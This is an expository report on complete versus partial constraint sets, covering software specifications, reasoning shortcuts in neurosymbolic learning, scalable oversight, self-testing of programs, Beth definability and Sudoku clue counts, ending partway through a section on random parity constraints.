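# When satisfying constraints guarantees a correct answer: complete and partial constraint sets

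## What it means for constraints to fix an answer

Some problems come with conditions that anyone can check without knowing the solution. In a well-made Sudoku, a completed grid is correct if it keeps the printed clues and every row, column and box contains each digit once. Other conditions are just as easy to check, but wrong answers can also meet them. For example, a witness's account of an evening should not contradict itself, but many false accounts are consistent. How much someone learns from seeing an answer meet the conditions depends on whether those conditions rule out every wrong answer.

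A *constraint* is a condition, on one answer or on several together, that a person or program can test without knowing the correct answer. A *label* is a correct answer that comes from outside the constraints, such as a solution from a puzzle book's answer page or a confirmed diagnosis attached to an X-ray. The *feasible set* consists of the answers that satisfy every constraint.

Computer scientists usually express such problems as constraint satisfaction problems. *Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines these as a set of variables, a finite range of values for each, and constraints on which combinations of values may occur together. Any assignment that meets all the constraints is a solution, and nothing more is needed for it to be correct. Sometimes, though, the constraints capture only the part of a question that the person asking knows how to check. The *correct answers*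 are then the ones that answer the question itself, whether or not anyone can list them. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean an imaginary judge that always gives the right verdict, and concede that nobody has access to it except in the most trivial cases.

### The containment condition

Let F be the feasible set, which contains every answer that passes all the checks, and let A be the set of correct answers. Passing the checks guarantees correctness exactly when F lies inside A. A constraint set is *complete* if this holds and *partial* if some wrong answer passes every check.

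A constraint can also be *over-strict*, meaning that it rejects some correct answers, so part of A falls outside F. A set of constraints can accept wrong answers, reject correct ones, do both or do neither.

A small programming task in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both partial and over-strict checks. A program receives a sorted list and a number. It must return the leftmost position at which the number occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right output is 1. A check that only tests whether the item at the returned position is 20 also accepts 2 and 3, so it is partial and can certify a wrong program. A check that requires a position in the list, with no provision for −1, rejects the right output whenever the number is absent, so it is over-strict and can reject a correct program.

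Checks that pass every answer, or none, are easy to write by accident. Every answer passes when there is no real check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the example of a program whose only stated guarantee is "true", which any program meets. When checks contradict each other, no answer passes and F is empty. The empty set lies inside every set, including the set of correct answers, so contradictory checks are complete but useless. Getting an answer, rather than only avoiding wrong ones, also requires at least one correct answer to pass.

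### Sorting three digits

If the task is to sort the list 3, 1, 2 and the output is a list of three digits, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible outputs, and only 1, 2, 3 is correct. *What is a sorting function* gives the textbook definition of sorting by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, which requires that the output be a reordering of the input and that no item be larger than the one after it.

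The constraint "in order" leaves 220 of the 1,000 lists, including 0, 0, 0 and 4, 7, 7. There are 220 ways to pick three digits with repeats allowed, ignoring order, and each pick has exactly one ordering that passes. The constraint "same items as the input" leaves the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3. Only the list 1, 2, 3 satisfies both constraints.

So two partial constraints can together make a complete set. The share of answers that a check eliminates doesn't determine whether it is complete. "Same items" eliminates 99.4% of the possible lists but is still partial, because five of the six remaining lists are wrong.

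Programmers sometimes write down only half of the definition of sorting. A lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a program that satisfies "in order" by ignoring its input and writing 1, 2, 3 and so on over the array. This program returns the right answer for the list 3, 1, 2, but it also returns 1, 2, 3 for the list 5, 3, 9, which is wrong. When a program is being tested rather than a single output, the containment condition has to hold for every input the program may receive.

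Whether a constraint is complete also depends on which answers are considered possible, even when the question and the check stay the same. Suppose the program can only swap items within the list, as many sorting routines do. Then it can produce only six outputs from 3, 1, 2, all with the right items, so "in order" is complete by itself. If the output may have any length, the empty list is also in order, as the course notes *Week 9* point out, and the feasible set for "in order" is infinite.

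### Several correct answers, and parts of an answer

A complete set of constraints can allow more than one correct answer. If the task is to find a whole number other than 1 and 91 that divides 91, a single division can check each candidate. Only 7 and 13 pass, and both are correct, so the check is complete. If the task is instead to find the smallest prime factor of 91, the same check is only partial, because 13 passes but is wrong.

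*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of intended outputs for each input, and requires that only one output pass when the task has a single intended output. Requiring a unique answer when the question does not ask for one can make the checks too strict. This happened on 2 of 188 programming problems, where the paper's automated system added requirements that the problem did not state, such as a rule for breaking ties, in order to leave one answer.

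A partial constraint set can also settle a narrower question without determining the full answer. In the sorting task, "same items" leaves six candidate lists, but the digits in each list add up to 6, so the sum is certain even though the order is not. In general, a narrower question is settled when all feasible answers imply the same result for it and at least one of them is correct. If an overly strict check has excluded the correct answer, the remaining answers may all imply the same false result.

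Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, make that proviso a standing assumption, and one of their examples shows an answer settled in part. A neural network sees images of five kinds of handwritten digit, 0 to 4, and has to work out which digit each kind shows. Nobody tells it the digits. It learns only some sums:

- two images of the first kind add up to 0;
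- the first and second kinds add up to 1;
- the third and fourth add up to 5;
- the third and fifth add up to 6.

The first kind must be 0 and the second must be 1, but the other three are not settled. They could be 2, 3, 4, as intended, or 3, 2, 3 or 4, 1, 2, which also fit the sums. If no two kinds can show the same digit, only the intended reading is possible.

### Who decides what counts as correct

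The containment condition compares the feasible set with the correct answers, so someone has to define the correct answers. For sorting, this takes no extra work because the two constraints define the task. It is harder when someone has a question in mind but hasn't fully stated it.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do, is correct. In one of the article's examples, a program should return the elements that two lists have in common. The language model GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet the empty list satisfies it for any inputs. To fix this, the specification must also require that every shared element appear in the result. Both original requirements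 are true of the right answer, and checking them does not reveal that a third is missing, which may be why the gap was easy to miss.

### A clash of words

Papers on specifications use the words "sound" and "complete" in conflicting senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound when it accepts only correct outputs, and complete when it accepts all correct outputs. Their "sound" therefore means what "complete" means in this report, and a specification they call incomplete has an over-strict constraint. Barr and colleagues use the words the same way, as do *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *AuXSpec* (2026).

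Lahiri, Feng and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid outputs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) likewise uses "post-completeness" as the name of its measure of the ability to reject incorrect outputs.

| Property of the checks | Term here | Agarwal and colleagues, Dai and colleagues | Lahiri, Feng and colleagues |
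|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that passes is correct | complete | sound | complete |
| Something wrong passes | partial | unsound | incomplete |
| Everything correct passes | not over-strict | complete | sound |
| Something correct fails | over-strict | incomplete | unsound |

Both camps' definitions make sense. One treats a specification as a test of outputs, which is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. The other treats it as a description of a program, which is sound if everything it says is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. Huang and colleagues take the second view furthest. They measure both properties against the program as it stands, so a complete specification of a faulty program would accurately describe the fault. When a paper reports the share of specifications that are "complete", the figure means little until the reader knows which definition the paper uses.

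### Supervising systems whose answers people cannot label

The distinction is useful for supervising AI systems. Developers commonly train and test these systems against labels, which become scarce or unreliable as the tasks get harder. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert would have to read all those pages to produce a single label.

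Even where people can supply labels, the labels may be poor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their judgements were logically consistent, in that they never ranked a pair both ways, but they were right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper's language model, tuned without human labels, was right 80% of the time.

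People who cannot label an answer may still be able to check it, and in the best case the check is complete. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the example of whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. Finding such an assignment can be very hard. If an AI system supplies one, a person can substitute it into the formula and confirm that the formula can be satisfied, without having to trust the system. If the system just answers "no", the person has no assignment to test, so even here the check is complete for only one of the two possible replies.

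More often the available checks are partial. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested chess programs that play far better than any human. Nobody could tell whether a program's evaluation of a given position was correct, but anyone can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling must leave the evaluation unchanged. In some positions, rotation changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points, which proves that at least one of the two evaluations was badly wrong. Passing the check proves much less, because a program that rated every position a draw would pass it and the paper's other checks.

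Partial checks are even riskier when they guide training, because training may produce whichever passing answer is easiest to reach. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, tried to teach a network to locate a walking person in video by requiring only that the position change at a constant speed. Reporting the same position in every frame meets that requirement, because a speed of zero is constant. Without a further safeguard, the network always learned to do this.

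In the examples above, changing the question or the range of possible answers was enough to turn a partial check into a complete one, or the reverse. This gives some reason to doubt that whole fields can be sorted into complete and partial. Mathematics might seem to belong on the complete side because proof checkers exist, and forecasting on the partial side because forecasts can agree with the laws of probability and still be wrong. Later sections test whether fields can be sorted this way.

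## Theory: when satisfying the constraints guarantees a correct answer

Suppose a problem has one correct answer, and that answer satisfies all the constraints. The constraints are complete if no other answer satisfies them, and partial otherwise. Finding a second answer that satisfies them proves they are partial, but proving they are complete can be much harder because it requires showing that no such answer exists.

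### Reasoning shortcuts

Much of the recent theory comes from neurosymbolic AI. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns an image into symbols, and fixed logical rules turn the symbols into an answer. The training data usually has labels for the final answers but not for the symbols. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong mapping from images to symbols that still satisfies all the rules.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of the subject, gives a driving example. A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, so its driving never reveals the mistake, even with data covering every combination of lights and pedestrians. The mistake becomes visible only when someone reuses the network, for instance in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would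 then drive on with pedestrians in the road.

Takemura and colleagues treat shortcuts as extra solutions to a constraint problem. Their first example has four network outputs, n0 to n3, which have to match the digits 0 to 3 one-to-one. The intended assignment is 0, 1, 2, 3, and there are two rules:

- n0 + n3 = 3
- n1 + n2 = 3

Before the rules apply, 24 one-to-one assignments are possible. Only the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2) add up to 3, so one pair must go to n0 and n3 and the other to n1 and n2. The pairs can be placed in two ways, and each pair can go in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments pass, seven of which are shortcuts. Written in the order n0, n1, n2, n3, the eight are 0123, 0213, 3120, 3210, 1032, 1302, 2031 and 2301.

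A single label removes most of them. If someone confirms that n1 is 1, only 0123 and 3120 remain. (The paper's introduction says that four remain, but its appendix works the case through and gets two, which agrees with the list above.)

### Symmetries of the rules

Exchanging 0 and 3 throughout any of the eight passing assignments gives an assignment that also passes. So does exchanging 1 and 2, or trading the pair 0, 3 for the pair 1, 2. A *symmetry* of the rules is a relabelling of the digits that turns every passing assignment into a passing assignment. If a symmetry changes the intended answer, the rules are partial, because the changed answer also passes.

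The simplest relabelling swaps two digits. If such a swap turns one assignment that satisfies the rules into another, the rules allow at least two answers. The answer can therefore be unique only if no swap does this, a condition that Takemura and colleagues call discrimination.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as their next example shows. Three outputs have to match the digits 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The rules are that n1 comes one step after n0, and n2 one step after n1. The assignments 012, 120 and 201 all satisfy both rules. Swapping any two digits reverses their order around the circle and breaks a rule, so the rules pass the swap test. But moving every digit on by one step breaks neither rule, which is why there are three answers.

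Ruling out every kind of symmetry, not only swaps, still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Adding the rule that n0 is not 2 removes 201 and leaves 012 and 120. The only relabelling that turns 012 into 120 shifts each digit by one step, and it also turns 120 into the forbidden 201. The reverse relabelling fails too, because it turns 012 into 201. These rules therefore have no symmetry except the one that changes nothing, but they still allow two answers.

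Another candidate condition, that the rules link all the outputs together, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a unique answer. The rotation rules connect all three outputs but leave three answers, while the five-digit puzzle from the previous section splits into unconnected parts and has a single one-to-one solution. Still, a missing link seems to explain the multiple answers in the four-digit example, where no rule connects n0 and n3 with n1 and n2. Takemura and colleagues leave open which structural conditions would guarantee uniqueness. For now, symmetry is an easy way to find a second answer, but failing to find one that way doesn't prove that the answer is unique.

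### The cost of proving uniqueness

A second passing assignment is easy to check once found, and it proves that the answer is not unique. There may be no short proof of uniqueness, because such a proof must rule out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding uniqueness is *coNP-complete*, which places it among the hardest problems for which a "no" answer can always be proved with short, easily checked evidence.

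Their proof turns any logical formula with true-or-false variables into the rules of an assignment puzzle. The intended assignment always satisfies these rules, and any other assignment satisfies them only if it encodes a way of making the formula true. The intended assignment is therefore the only solution exactly when nothing makes the formula true. A fast method for deciding uniqueness in every case would also decide whether any formula can be made true, which would prove that P = NP, a result few computer scientists expect.

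The translation also pairs each shortcut with one solution of the formula. Counting shortcuts is therefore *#P-complete*, as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, so people often estimate the number of remaining answers instead. A later section describes the methods.

The problem remains difficult even for someone who already knows the intended answer. That answer is part of the input, and knowing it doesn't reveal whether the rules allow any other answer. The result concerns the worst case over all possible rule sets, so particular cases can be easy. It also gives no figure for how long the best method must take.

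### How many labels it takes to choose

When several assignments satisfy the rules, labels for some of the outputs can identify the intended one. If each output can take r values, m labels can distinguish at most rᵐ assignments. So if k shortcuts also satisfy the rules, a method that always identifies the intended assignment needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Labelling every output on which the assignments that satisfy the rules disagree is always enough.

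In the four-digit example there are eight assignments and four values, so the lower bound is two labels and the upper bound is four. Asking about n0 and then n1 achieves the lower bound. Asking about n3 after n0 adds no information, because the rule n0 + n3 = 3 already gives the answer. The rotation example needs only one label, because a rotation changes every digit, so a label on any output reveals it. A swap of 1 and 2 leaves 0 and 3 unchanged, so a label on an output that shows 0 cannot reveal it.

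Takemura and colleagues suggest repeatedly requesting a label for the output that takes the most distinct values across the remaining assignments. The number of labels needed never exceeds the number of shortcuts or the number of disputed outputs. But the method requires a list of the passing assignments, which can be hard to produce. Choosing the smallest sufficient set from a library of candidate labels is NP-hard in general.

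### Counts on eight benchmarks

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks in which shortcuts occur. Takemura and colleagues used a constraint solver to count the shortcuts in eight of these tasks, both when several outputs could share a symbol and when the assignment had to be one-to-one. They stopped the solver at 10,000.

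| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, sharing allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (whether two bits differ) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (equations between digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (matching objects in a scene) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes and colours) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
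| BDD-OIA (dashcam images) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (computer-generated driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Requiring a one-to-one assignment makes the rules complete in two of the eight tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, it leaves one shortcut, which adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens digit. All the training sums stay the same. For example, 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1, which is still 6, and 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3, which is still 12. This shortcut misreads all ten digits, so no single swap leads to it from the intended assignment, and the swap test would have missed it.

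Hand counts can go wrong even on small tasks. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) counted 49 passing assignments for the same sums when digits may share a value. Solving their equations gives six possibilities for the even digits and six for the odd ones, which combine into 36 assignments. This matches the solver's 35 shortcuts plus the intended assignment.

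Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the last four tasks in the table, and more examples could only lower the counts. They also cut Kandinsky from 18 symbols to 8. The solver took about half a second or less on every task, but these times are little guide to how long it takes to prove uniqueness. On the driving tasks it only had to find 10,000 alternatives, and the two tasks where it proved that none existed have just four and five outputs.

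The paper also measured how many labels a simple procedure needed to remove every shortcut, with sharing allowed. The procedure finds a shortcut, labels an output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. The digit tasks needed one or two labels. Kandinsky needed 8 labels for 8 outputs and BDD-OIA needed 21 for 21, so the rules saved no labels on those tasks, at least with this way of choosing them. The procedure reportedly failed on SDD-OIA even after 100 rounds, which is puzzling because it never labels the same output twice and should finish within 21 rounds.

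### What the network is able to learn

Whether a rule is partial depends on which readings the network could learn. The formula that Bortolotti and colleagues use makes this explicit by counting the ways of turning the true symbols into predicted symbols for which the rules give the right output on every training example. The intended reading is always one of them, so a count above one means that shortcuts exist.

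If the network can learn any reading and the training data contain every combination of symbols, the count has a simple expression. Marconato and colleagues group the combinations by the output they produce. A group of s combinations contributes a factor of sˢ, because each member can be read as any member of the same group, and the count is the product of these factors.

Take the *exclusive-or* of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ. The combinations 00 and 11 produce 0, while 01 and 10 produce 1, so the count is 2² × 2² = 16, of which 15 are shortcuts. (The version of the formula printed by Bortolotti and colleagues takes the product over combinations instead of outputs. It gives 256 here, which is the number of all possible readings and so cannot be right.)

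With three bits, changing which readings count as possible can even reverse which of two rules looks more ambiguous. The table compares "and", which is 1 only when all three bits are 1, with exclusive-or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Readings the network could learn | Readings that fit "and" | Readings that fit exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| any change of three bits into three bits | 823,543 | 65,536 |
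| each true bit affects only one predicted bit | 6 | 24 |
| one reader, applied to each bit separately | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives the first row, as 7⁷ × 1¹ for "and" and 4⁴ × 4⁴ for exclusive-or. Bortolotti and colleagues computed the second row with a solver. The 6 readings for "and" are the six orders in which the bits can appear. Exclusive-or allows the same six orders, each with either none or any two of the bits flipped, which makes 24. These figures assume complete training data. With a single training example, the 24 rises to 192, and the 6 rises to 48 if the example's output is 1 or 336 if it is 0.

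Suppose a network is trained on the sums of two handwritten digits. If it reads both images together, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings that fit every sum. If it applies the same reader to each image separately, only the intended reading fits, because a pair of identical digits c has to add up to 2c. Marconato and colleagues saw the same contrast in training when they examined, for each of three training methods, 30 runs that fitted the labels as well as possible. Networks that read both digits together learned shortcuts in 83% to 100% of the runs, depending on the method, while networks that read them separately learned shortcuts in none.

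Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) found the exact condition that guarantees a correct answer for a single reader in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*. The learner sees groups of M images, each with the result of a known function of their true labels, such as the sum. The condition, *M-unambiguity*, is that when all M images share one label, the result is different for each possible label. Sums and products of digits meet this condition. For example, M copies of 3 and M copies of 5 have different sums and different products. The exclusive-or of two bits doesn't meet it, because 00 and 11 both give 0.

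The condition is necessary because the data could consist of a single image repeated. The labels in every group would then be identical, and confusing two labels that give the same result would never cause a visible error. The harder part of the proof is showing that the condition is also sufficient for any distribution of images.

The same rule can be complete for one collection of examples and partial for another, which is why two shortcuts remain in MNIST-Half even though its rules are also sums. Wang and colleagues assume that the images in a group come independently from the same source, so two 3s will sometimes appear together. MNIST-Half has only four sums, and none of them pairs a 2, 3 or 4 with itself.

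Adding a different kind of rule can make up for missing examples. In another task from Marconato and colleagues, the network is trained on the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. These fit the intended reading, but they also fit a network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, respectively. The products of the same pairs don't constrain how the network reads 2. Only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products, and the networks trained on both learned the right digits.

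Wang and colleagues also consider a network that gets almost all the group results right. Suppose it misreads 1% of images, and a pair's result is certain to be wrong only when both images are misread in the same way. If all the misreadings are of one kind, this happens in only 1 in 10,000 pairs. In general, an error rate of e on the groups guarantees only that the error rate on single images is of the order of the M-th root of e. The guarantee is stronger for sums. Changing any one digit always changes the sum, so the two error rates are proportional. A product, however, stays at zero when one digit is zero and another is misread. If the condition fails, a network can misread every image and still get every group right.

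Real networks output probabilities, so they can mix readings. In the common methods based on probabilistic logic, a mixture of two passing readings can also pass, so two definite readings can give rise to infinitely many uncertain ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* shows that if there are no definite shortcuts, there are no shortcuts of any kind, provided that mixing readings that imply different outputs always lowers the network's confidence in its best output. The survey also reports a theorem by He and Li (2025) that a task is learnable exactly when its constraint problem has a single solution. Otherwise, the error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. For symbols that the data cannot tell apart, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) treats equal probability for each possibility as ideal, since nothing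 favours one over another.

### From finite puzzles to functions

So far the number of possible answers has been finite. A program that accepts any whole number has infinitely many inputs, and tests can only cover some of them. Suppose the task is to square a number, and a program returns the right result for 0, 1 and 2. The function x² passes, but so does

x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2),

because the added term is zero at all three test points. At x = 3 the correct value is 9 and this function gives 15. Multiplying the added term by any other function gives yet another candidate that passes, so the feasible set is infinite. Adding tests doesn't change this, since the same trick works for any finite list of test points.

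If the program is sure to compute a polynomial of degree at most d, however, its values at d + 1 different points determine that polynomial. The degree is the highest power of x. If two such polynomials agree at all d + 1 points, their difference has degree at most d and is zero at each of those points. A polynomial of degree at most d has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the difference is zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same.

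The tests at 0, 1 and 2 are therefore complete if the candidates are polynomials of degree at most 2, but partial if cubics are also possible. For cubics, one more test at any other point is enough. The guarantee depends on the limit on the degree, which no finite set of tests can establish. That limit has to come from knowledge of how the program was built.

A degree limit also makes random testing effective. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree on at most three inputs. So if a tester picks one input at random from a million, a wrong cubic has at most a 3 in a million chance of giving the right value.

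### Self-testing

The same pattern holds for yes-or-no functions, where the numbers are finite. An input of ten bits has 1,024 possible values, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. Each tested input halves the number of functions that match the results so far. Without further constraints, 1,000 correct test results still leave 2²⁴ functions, or about 17 million, and only testing all 1,024 inputs leaves one.

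In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do far better for functions with enough internal structure. Their method, *self-testing*, compares a program's outputs with each other at random inputs. The simplest case uses the additivity identity

f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and where f gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. Checking the identity takes three runs of the program and no correct values from outside.

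Only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions satisfy the identity. Every ten-bit string is a combination of strings that contain a single 1, so the identity determines f everywhere from its values on those ten strings. Those values can be chosen freely, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. Each function has a fixed set of bit positions and returns yes when an odd number of them contain a 1.

The constraint therefore eliminates almost every function but is still partial. One of the remaining functions picks out no positions and always outputs "no". Later experiments show that training can drift towards trivial solutions like this one. Ten anchors, the correct values on the ten strings with a single 1, leave exactly one function, and nine of them leave two. Ten labels on badly chosen strings may also leave more than one function, because the label for x ⊕ y adds nothing once the labels for x and y are known.

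For ten bits, a computer could check the identity on all 1,048,576 ordered pairs of inputs. A hundred bits give too many pairs to check, so a tester samples pairs at random and learns only that the identity holds for most of them. The central result for this case is that if a yes-or-no function violates the identity on a fraction δ of all pairs, it agrees with some additive function on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs. This bound comes from a later proof, and the original was somewhat weaker. Two different additive functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if δ is below a quarter, only one additive function can be that close.

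The number of pairs a tester needs doesn't depend on the length of the input. If the identity failed on 1% of pairs or more, 300 random pairs would all pass less than 5% of the time. So 300 passes are good evidence that the program matches an additive function on at least 99% of inputs. The number of anchors, however, grows by one for each input bit.

A program with occasional errors could be wrong on one of the anchor strings, which the tester uses to choose among the additive functions. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's tester therefore computes f(x) indirectly. It picks a random string r and computes f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r), which equals f(x) if f is additive. Taken separately, x ⊕ r and r are both random strings, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time. A majority vote over three choices of r is right more than 99.8% of the time. The tester compares these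 corrected values with the anchors. Users can apply the same correction afterwards to get reliable answers from a slightly faulty program.

Without the correction, rare errors can remain. A program that computes an additive function but gives the wrong answer on one non-zero string out of 1,024 violates the identity on about 0.29% of pairs. A test of 300 random pairs would miss the error 42% of the time. The guarantee covers most inputs, counting each equally, so the program can still be wrong on an input that matters.

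### Definability

Logicians studied the general question before neural networks existed. In 1900 the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a set of axioms doesn't determine the meaning of one of its terms. The method is to find two interpretations that satisfy all the axioms and agree on every other term, but disagree on that one. Each shortcut above forms such a pair with the intended interpretation, because it keeps the rules and the observed sums fixed but changes what the images mean.

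The positive integers make a good illustration. Suppose that a set P of integers has to satisfy two rules:

- zero is not in P, and for every other integer n, exactly one of n and −n is in P;
- the sum of two members of P is in P.

The positive integers and the negative integers each satisfy both rules. Changing the sign of every integer preserves addition, so any rule about addition alone that one set satisfies, the other satisfies too. Requiring the product of any two members of P to be in P excludes the negative integers, because −1 times −1 is 1, and leaves only the positive integers.

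Padoa's method proves that a term is undetermined. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some" individuals. If the axioms never allow two such interpretations, the term can be explicitly defined using only the other terms. For example, an integer is positive exactly when it is not zero and is the sum of four squares. In first-order logic, then, rules that fix a unique answer always imply a formula for it, though the formula may be hard to find.

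Beth's theorem requires uniqueness in every structure that satisfies the axioms, including unintended infinite ones. For example, if the first person in a finite line is unmarked and marks alternate from each person to the next, these rules determine who is marked. Yet no first-order formula that uses only "stands before" picks out the marked people in finite lines of every length. Beth's theorem doesn't apply because the same axioms also allow infinite lines with a first and a last person, in which the people near the end are infinitely far from the start. The marked and unmarked people near the end can be switched without breaking the rules, so the rules are complete only if such lines are excluded.

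For finite problems, Padoa's method can be carried out with a solver. The solver is given two copies of the rules, one for each candidate answer, with the same given facts in both and a requirement that the answers differ. If it finds such a pair, the rules allow more than one answer. If it proves that no such pair exists, they allow at most one. Takemura and colleagues start from the intended answer and search for others, but this version doesn't require knowing the answer. It can also test whether the rules determine a particular part of the answer, by applying the requirement to differ only to that part. It cannot detect a rule that is too strict, so a unique answer may still be wrong.

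## Methods for estimating how many answers remain

If a solver finds two answers that satisfy the rules, the rules are partial, but we still don't know how many answers remain. Someone deciding whether to add a rule, pay for more labels or use an answer as it stands needs to know how much the answers in the feasible set differ. People measure this *remaining freedom* by the number of answers, their spread on some quantity of interest, or the loss from acting on the wrong one.

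### Exact counts

Counting a set doesn't always require listing it. A 4 × 4 Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 4 and has four 2 × 2 boxes. Relabelling the digits of a completed grid keeps it valid, and there are 24 ways to relabel the four digits. Fixing the top-left box as 1, 2 over 3, 4 leaves 12 ways to complete the grid, so there are 24 × 12 = 288 grids in total. Similar shortcuts let a computer count the ordinary 9 × 9 grids, of which there are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960, or about 6.67 × 10²¹.

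General-purpose counting programs pick a variable, count the solutions for each of its values and add the results. If the rest of the problem splits into parts with no constraints between them, the programs count each part separately and multiply the counts. The result is correct whenever they finish, but the number of cases can double with each added variable.

Each clue in a Sudoku is a constraint, and a proper puzzle has enough clues to leave exactly one solution. Seven clues are never enough, because at least two digits don't appear among them, and swapping those digits throughout any solution gives another solution. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, showed by exhaustive computer search that no puzzle with 16 clues has a unique solution. This result also rules out proper puzzles with fewer clues, since adding correct clues to one would give a proper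 16-clue puzzle. Proper puzzles with 17 clues exist, so 17 is the minimum.

The search relied on what the paper calls unavoidable sets. If two 5s and two 9s sit at the corners of a rectangle that spans only two boxes, swapping the 5s with the 9s gives another valid grid, so any puzzle with a unique solution must include at least one of those four cells as a clue. For each grid, the program found many such sets, listed every choice of 16 cells that included a cell from each set, and tested each choice with a Sudoku solver. Swapping digits, rows or columns in permitted ways doesn't affect whether a 16-clue puzzle exists, so the program had to search only 5,472,730,538 essentially different grids. The search took about 800 processor-years.

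The 17 clues come from a setter who already knows the grid. A solver who starts with an empty grid and asks for the contents of one cell at a time needs more cells in the worst case. Each reply is one of nine digits, so 22 replies can distinguish at most 9²², or about 9.8 × 10²⁰, grids. This is fewer than the number of completed grids, so by the label bound from the previous section the solver needs at least 23 queries. A closer count raises this to 25, because a digit cannot repeat within a row, so the second query in a row has at most eight possible replies and the third at most seven.

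The 4 × 4 case shows the same gap. Four replies can distinguish at most 4⁴ = 256 of the 288 grids, so a solver needs at least five queries in the worst case. Yet some 4 × 4 puzzles have only four clues, because the setter can choose cells that determine the grid. The solver doesn't know which cells those are.

Even when a setter chooses the clues, 17 are rarely enough to determine a Sudoku grid. The known 17-clue puzzles have 46,294 essentially different solution grids, about one in 118,000 of all such grids. *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026) proves that most very large grids need clues in nearly all their cells. It also gives a 16 × 16 grid that needs 80 clues, although the conjectured minimum for that size is 56.

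A count can also include differences that are irrelevant to the question. *Projected counting* counts only the distinct answers to that question. An example from Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, has four numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 63, with a below 10, b below 30, and c + d equal to 8 when the addition wraps round at 64. There are 10 × 30 × 64 = 19,200 solutions, but only 10 answers remain if the question concerns only a, and one remains if it concerns only the wrapped sum of c and d.

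### Halving the set with random constraints

When a set of answers is too large to count exactly, a program can cut it down at random until the remainder is small enough to list. Each candidate answer is a string of bits. The program picks random bit positions and tosses a coin to decide whether an odd or an even number of them must contain a 1. Any given string passes this *parity constraint* with probability one half, and whether it passes does not affect the probability that another string does. Each constraint therefore keeps about half of the solutions.

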